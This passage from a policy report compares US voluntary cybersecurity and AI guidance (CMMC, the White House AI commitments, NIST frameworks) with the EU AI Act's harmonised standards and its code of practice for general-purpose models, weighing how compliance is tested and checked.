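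The first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement on 10 November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) cites the department's forecast that about 35% of defence companies would need an outside assessment every three years, and 2% could assess themselves against the same requirements.

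On 13 July 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, suspended the second phase and kept the self-assessments. The main reason was the effect on small businesses, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small company about $593,800. That agency exists to support small companies and the figure is the top of its range, but even a fraction of it would be a lot for a machine shop with 20 employees.

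There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only about 100 and that experts thought thousands were necessary. The department had estimated that about 220,000 companies would fall under CMMC, and 35% of that is 77,000. To assess them all every three years, each assessor would have to finish more than 250 assessments a year, or about one every working day. A 2025 audit also found that the department had not properly checked assessors' eligibility before authorising them, according to Reuters' *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks*.

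Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, had objections beyond cost. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. She argued that an assessment describes one moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also pointed out that CMMC protects data but doesn't cover production-line machinery, which an attacker could shut down without stealing any files.

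The point about machinery is a good reason to widen the test. The point about timing is a weaker argument for a pause, because a self-assessment also describes one moment, and the person making it has more reason to be generous. If assessments go out of date quickly, the department needs more frequent ones.

More than half of the 1,100 or so responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause, though many presumably came from companies that would have had to pay for the assessments. The assessors would lose business, but they were right to ask how anyone would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department who helped to create CMMC, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

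*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the task force reviewing the CMMC programme outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October. For now, the Department of Defense relies on self-assessments and a limited number of assessments by its own staff. That is better than in 2019, when it had no process, but most contractors still assess themselves.

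### Scoring the White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first voluntary AI commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor the results.

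Wang and colleagues did the monitoring themselves. They split the wording of the eight promises into 30 indicators and scored each of the 16 companies yes or no on each one. The promise on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately, then the whole team settled the disagreements. They accepted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

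| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none met all three indicators. Only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for the promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws. Half the companies scored zero on it, which is surprising because a reward has to be publicised to attract reports.

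All 16 companies met the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium. Wang and colleagues did not give them a further point for sharing information about risks there because they could not tell whether the companies had done so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models for testing.

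These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the promises did not include publishing evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures private. Some companies that signed also develop few models of their own, so the promise on weights hardly applied to them. The high average of 92.2% for labelling AI-made audio and images is inflated because companies without models that generate audio or images got full marks. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9%.

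The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or nearly a quarter. The team blamed much of this on vague wording, such as a promise to work on "advancing privacy", which could cover many different actions. If two people using the same rubric read the promises differently, a company could easily believe it had kept a promise that outsiders think it broke.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, but companies advertise that anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. The members may have taken the promises more seriously, or may already have had safety teams and published documents.

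The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Supporters can describe the pledges as a first step, since California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Critics can reply that the pledges made it easier for Congress to do nothing, and there is still no general federal AI law. Both effects are plausible, and the scores are not evidence for one over the other.

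### A customer, a test and a check

The three records suggest that guidance needs a customer or court that asks about it, a test a company can fail, and someone outside the company to check.

| Scheme | Who asked | A test that a company could fail | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework | Nobody with power over most companies | None | Agencies, in three of 16 sectors by 2022 |
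| SP 800-171 before CMMC | The Defense Department, by contract | 110 requirements | Mostly the contractor, with a few audits |
| White House commitments | The White House, without penalties | None until researchers wrote one | Researchers, from public documents |

None of the earlier voluntary schemes combined a paying customer, a clear test, and checks by the customer, so the evidence comes mostly from failures. NIST SP 800-171 is the most informative case because it had the first two, and auditors still found contractors without strong passwords. A contract requirement evidently does little if the customer never checks whether contractors comply.

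A check also needs a good test. Even if CMMC's assessors had all been competent and available, they would still have missed an insecure production line, because their test did not cover it. Officials also need measurements to defend a scheme when its opponents complain about the cost, and EPA could at least cite its 146 utilities.

Checking compliance is the part of these schemes that costs companies money, so it attracts the most opposition. OMB ended the software attestation requirement in January 2026, and the Pentagon suspended outside assessments less than six months later. Both cited the burden on companies. Officials left NIST's underlying documents in place, presumably because companies spend little on guidance when nobody checks whether they follow it.

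Courts can also ask questions, but usually after something has gone wrong. The DoD OIG supported five investigations connected with contractors' cybersecurity in the two years to 2023, few compared with the 12,075 contractors in its earlier count. The Texas clause on the Generative AI Profile could work similarly, since a judge would look at the clinic's records only after the attorney general sued.

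### Where frontier AI differs

The objections that stopped CMMC would matter much less for the largest AI developers. Even for a company at SB 53's revenue threshold, $593,800 is about 0.12% of annual revenue. Assessors would also have to examine perhaps a dozen companies instead of 77,000.

But having so few companies makes it harder for a customer to be strict. If a bolt supplier fails an assessment, the Pentagon can usually buy bolts elsewhere. An agency that turned away a leading developer would have only two or three comparable models to choose from, and might prefer to accept an excuse. Independent assessors would probably also be hard to find, since many specialists work for the developers.

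The models also change much faster than contractors' computer systems. The government took more than five years to go from the first version of CMMC to its first phase, and the certificates would have lasted three years. A developer may release several generations of models in that time, so an assessor would have to examine each major model as well as the company.

The most serious difference is in measurement. An assessor can see whether a contractor uses multifactor authentication, but there is no equally clear test of whether a model would give a novice real help with a pathogen. The American and British institutes got conflicting results even on o1's hacking abilities. A certificate based on a poor test could reassure customers about a model that was still dangerous.

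The security of model weights is an exception. It is mostly ordinary computer security, which auditors have tested for decades, and it is where companies scored lowest on the White House commitments. An agency buying access to a powerful model could require the developer to let outside specialists try to steal a dummy set of weights before the contract starts and once a year after that. If they succeeded, the agency could withhold payment until the developer fixed the weakness. Existing contracting powers would allow this, and the developer would not have to publish anything about its defences. The test would not show what customers could do with the model through an ordinary account.

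## EU harmonised standards compared with NIST guidance

Most of the earlier US schemes lacked a clear test or anyone to check the results. The European Union tries to supply both through its 2024 AI Act, which sets binding requirements, and harmonised standards, which help companies meet them. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. NIST's guidance has no comparable legal effect.

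The EU has been slow to put harmonised standards for AI in place. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have cited only one standard for the AI Act, and the EU has postponed by at least a year the duties that the standards were meant to support. No harmonised standard covers the most capable models, so the EU uses a voluntary code of practice for them instead.

### From legal requirement to presumption

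The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements" into law and leave the technical details to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, the process has six steps:

1. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to hire staff or score loan applicants. They cover subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
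2. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies made up of national standards organisations. It sent the first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025.
3. A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards organisation. Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or draft.
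4. The national organisations collect public comments on the draft, and then the members vote.
5. The Commission reviews the finished standard and can refuse to endorse it.
6. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

After the last step, authorities must presume that a company that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. For example, a lender that built its own scoring model would normally have to convince an official that its safeguards were good enough, but if it had followed a cited standard, the official would have to show that they were not.

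Texas protects a company after it finds its own violation, while the EU's presumption of compliance applies before any violation is found and ends once an authority proves one. Companies in the EU may also show compliance without following the standards. If the standards are missing or poor, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", but as of February it had no plans to do so.

Under the Commission's review checklist, the standards should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and their tests should be reproducible. NIST deliberately left such choices to companies in its AI guidance. The Commission's checklist is hard to satisfy. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft EU standards in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

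### Risk management in three documents

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to run a documented risk-management process throughout the system's life. The company has to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. JTC 21 is drafting a standard to support this article. The AI RMF covers the same subject for any organisation that wants to use it.

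| | AI Act, Article 9 | Draft European standard | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | EU legislators | A JTC 21 working group led by Small Business Standards, which represents small firms | NIST, after workshops and public comments |
| What an official could check | Whether the company documented its risks, reduced them, and tested against measures it had set beforehand | Specific requirements and repeatable tests, if the final text satisfies the Commission's checklist | Whether the company has a process and a documented risk tolerance |
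| What follows from ignoring it | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and possible removal from the market | No penalty, but the company has to show compliance in another way | Nothing, unless a contract or another law refers to it |

Suppose the lender finds that its model wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. Under the AI RMF, it could reduce the problem, or decide that the problem falls within its risk tolerance and record the decision. Article 9 would instead require the lender to first remove or reduce the risk through the model's design, as far as technically feasible, and only then rely on measures such as extra checks or instructions for staff.

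Article 9 requires only that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable, and the lender still makes that judgement first, much as it would under the AI RMF. But under Article 9, an authority can disagree and fine the lender. The maximum fine for a lender with a turnover of €2 billion would be €60 million.

The standard should reduce disagreement by explaining how to estimate a risk and what evidence to keep. However, it might not set a numerical limit on differences between age groups. Without one, two lenders could follow the standard and reach different conclusions about the same model, which is also the main weakness of NIST's documents.

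The EU's checks before a product reaches the market are also weaker than they may sound. For credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's main high-risk list, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. US defence contractors judged their own security under a similar arrangement, and providers face the same temptation to rate themselves generously. However, the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. Authorities can demand to see it, and how well this works will depend on how often they do so.

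### Late standards and a postponed law

The EU planned for the standards to be ready before companies had to comply. That was already unlikely by April 2025, when CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that work due in August would continue into 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline for the standards |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act |
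| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first AI Act standard, EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys |

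The EU postponed its August 2026 deadline by 16 months with six days to spare. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, legislators blamed the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Companies that had already prepared may not have needed the extra time, and people whom a hiring or lending system treats unfairly must wait longer for protection.

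According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission had originally proposed applying the high-risk duties only once standards and other support tools were available. This would have been fair to companies, which could not follow standards that did not exist. But it would also have made the law's start date depend on how fast a committee worked, and that committee includes companies subject to the law. Fixed dates are better because nobody on the committee can gain more time by working slowly.

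The only standard that the Commission has cited covers the procedures of a company that provides high-risk systems, such as how it documents and maintains them. A lender could have excellent procedures and still have an inaccurate model, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and does not replace the standard on risk management. Its legal effect is somewhat uncertain, because the Commission's 2025 request described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, although the Commission has since treated Article 17 as eligible too.

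The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by the end of August 2027 for companies to have them by December. That would leave companies almost no time to put them into practice, so the standards need to arrive several months earlier.

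In the US, the duty to report red-team results ended with the 2023 order, before NIST had finished the guidance that the duty relied on. The AI Act's duties are still law, and changing their dates again would take another vote of the European Parliament and the member states.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The standards being developed cover high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models on which many of those systems run. The AI Act has separate duties for companies that provide such models, and those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, only a year after the Act entered into force. CEN and CENELEC could not have agreed on standards by then, so the Act lets these companies rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists.

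Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers, researchers and others, and published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter concerns models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, falls into this category.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the code measure by measure. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets out tiers of risk and criteria for accepting a risk. Within five business days of confirming the framework, the developer gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, the developer then identifies the systemic risks, tests the model with at least state-of-the-art methods,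 estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and gives independent evaluators access. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

Much of this resembles NIST's draft misuse-risk guidelines, but the code is stricter on two points. It requires developers to define their risk tiers in advance and to assess the risk of losing control over a model, as well as the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

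Under the code, as under NIST's guidance, each developer still chooses its own tiers and criteria, which is the most important gap in both. The AI Office can at least read a developer's full framework and question its choices, while a NIST official would have to rely on what the developer published or agreed to share.

The European Commission also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) to help with interpreting the code. The report covers Commitment 8, which requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. It compares this commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into a detailed checklist.

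Signing the code does not bring a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can give. It does give a company three more modest benefits:

- It can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties. A company that does not sign has the same duties and has to show that its own methods are adequate.
- It knows roughly what the AI Office will ask for, because the AI Office can check the company against commitments it has already made.
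- The Commission must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

These benefits became more valuable on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules that day. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

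Most leading developers signed the code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta is still subject to the Act, but by not signing it gave up the easiest way to show that it complies. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether signatories behave differently from Meta.

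The code is in some ways the EU's equivalent of a NIST guideline, since experts wrote it quickly, it is voluntary, and it is meant to serve until a standard exists. But EU law requires a company that ignores the code to explain to a regulator what it does instead, while companies usually don't have to explain ignoring a NIST guideline.

### Objections to the EU route

The first request for AI standards went out in 2023, and the first citation came more than three years later. NIST took nine months to produce its two companion documents. CEN-CENELEC argues that the extra time lets the standards reflect the state of the art and allows Europe's standards bodies to reach consensus. That is a good reason to take longer over a standard on hiring software, which will probably need much the same safeguards in 2030, but a poor one for tests of frontier models. This is partly why the code was a sensible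 choice for those models.

The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The new regulation will probably come too late to help with the first set of AI standards.

A second objection is that large companies dominate the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained about this to the Ombudsman. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its members' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name the clients they represent.

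The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is relevant but not strong, because the Commission has no official statistics, outsiders can't open the platform that holds the results, and respondents described their own interests. A consultant working for a technology company could presumably count as independent. JTC 21's platform records only which national organisation appointed each expert, so outsiders can't check these descriptions.

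The EU funds some counterweights to industry. It pays an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to ETUC for their work on all standards, not only AI. ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But even a well-funded consumer group would struggle to follow every working group, while a large company can assign an engineer to each.

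Corporate Europe Observatory suggested that the Commission apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise. It is right about that rule, but its answer doesn't address the simpler request to publish affiliations, which would still let company engineers sit on the committee.

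Readers may also have to pay for the European standards. DIN (2026), the German standards organisation, sold the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 while it was open for public comment, although some national organisations let people read drafts online for free. CEN and CENELEC get some of their funding from sales, so they have a reason to protect their copyright. Anyone can download NIST's documents for free, and NIST publishes the comments it receives.

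The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this question in March 2024, when it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only once a standard has been cited. On that reading, people should have had a right to see EN 18286 since October 2026, but not while they could still have influenced it. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the court took no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

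The most serious objection is that private bodies are deciding questions about people's rights. How much more often a lending model may wrongly reject older applicants than younger ones is partly a technical question but mainly one of fairness, and JTC 21's members are not accountable to voters. The European Commission (2025) made matters worse that January by writing that it was "not responsible for the content they produce".

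In its 2026 reply, the Commission accepted a larger role. It cited a 2016 judgment in which the Court of Justice required it to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail and to check the final drafts. It also noted that the European Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard after its citation, and that the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. NIST's guidance has no such procedure, but there is less need for one because the guidance has no legal effect by itself.

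On 25 November, the European Ombudsman largely sided with the Commission in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

This seems a fair result, but a difficulty remains. If JTC 21 writes an acceptable error gap into a standard, a private committee has made a decision about rights. If it leaves the figure to each company, companies can choose whatever suits them, and the standard doesn't meet the Commission's demand for clear requirements. NIST always leaves the figure to companies, so it avoids the first problem but accepts the second. On the few most sensitive questions, the EU could do better by having legislators set the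 figure, or having the Commission set it through common specifications.

### International standards and NIST's global plan

European and American work on AI standards overlaps mainly in two international bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish AI standards jointly. Under an agreement between ISO and CEN, Europe can adopt an international standard in full. The Commission prefers this where possible, and companies that sell in many countries would also rather follow one standard.

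For the AI Act, however, the Commission rejected the best-known candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, for which Anthropic and others hold certificates. It assessed the standard against Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm.

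If the lender's rejected applicants rarely complain, a biased model may pose little risk to the lender's objectives and still do the applicants a lot of harm. The AI RMF is closer to the AI Act here, since NIST tells organisations to consider harm to people as well as to themselves. But that doesn't help a company in Europe, because the Commission has not given the AI RMF any legal effect either.

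Biden's order gave NIST a role in the international work. NIST finished three documents on 26 July 2024, including its *Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5). It said the plan aimed to promote the development and use of consensus standards worldwide, cooperation and information sharing, and it suggested that people from more countries and disciplines take part. Wider participation is a reasonable answer to the complaint about large companies, but the plan could not compel anyone to act, and small organisations often lack the money to take part.

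Particular standards are hard to trace to the plan. The plan also stated how the US government wanted to behave, so it depended more on the president's support than a technical document would. The testing institute's newer task of promoting American dominance of international standards fits poorly with a plan based on cooperation, and may make other countries' experts more suspicious of American proposals.

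NIST's technical work could still become part of European standards. If a standards body takes up NIST's planned draft on testing AI systems and it becomes an ISO/IEC standard, CEN and CENELEC could adopt it as a European standard. The Commission would then review it as it reviewed ISO/IEC 42001. Since the draft will not set out specific methods, it would probably need much more detail to pass that review.
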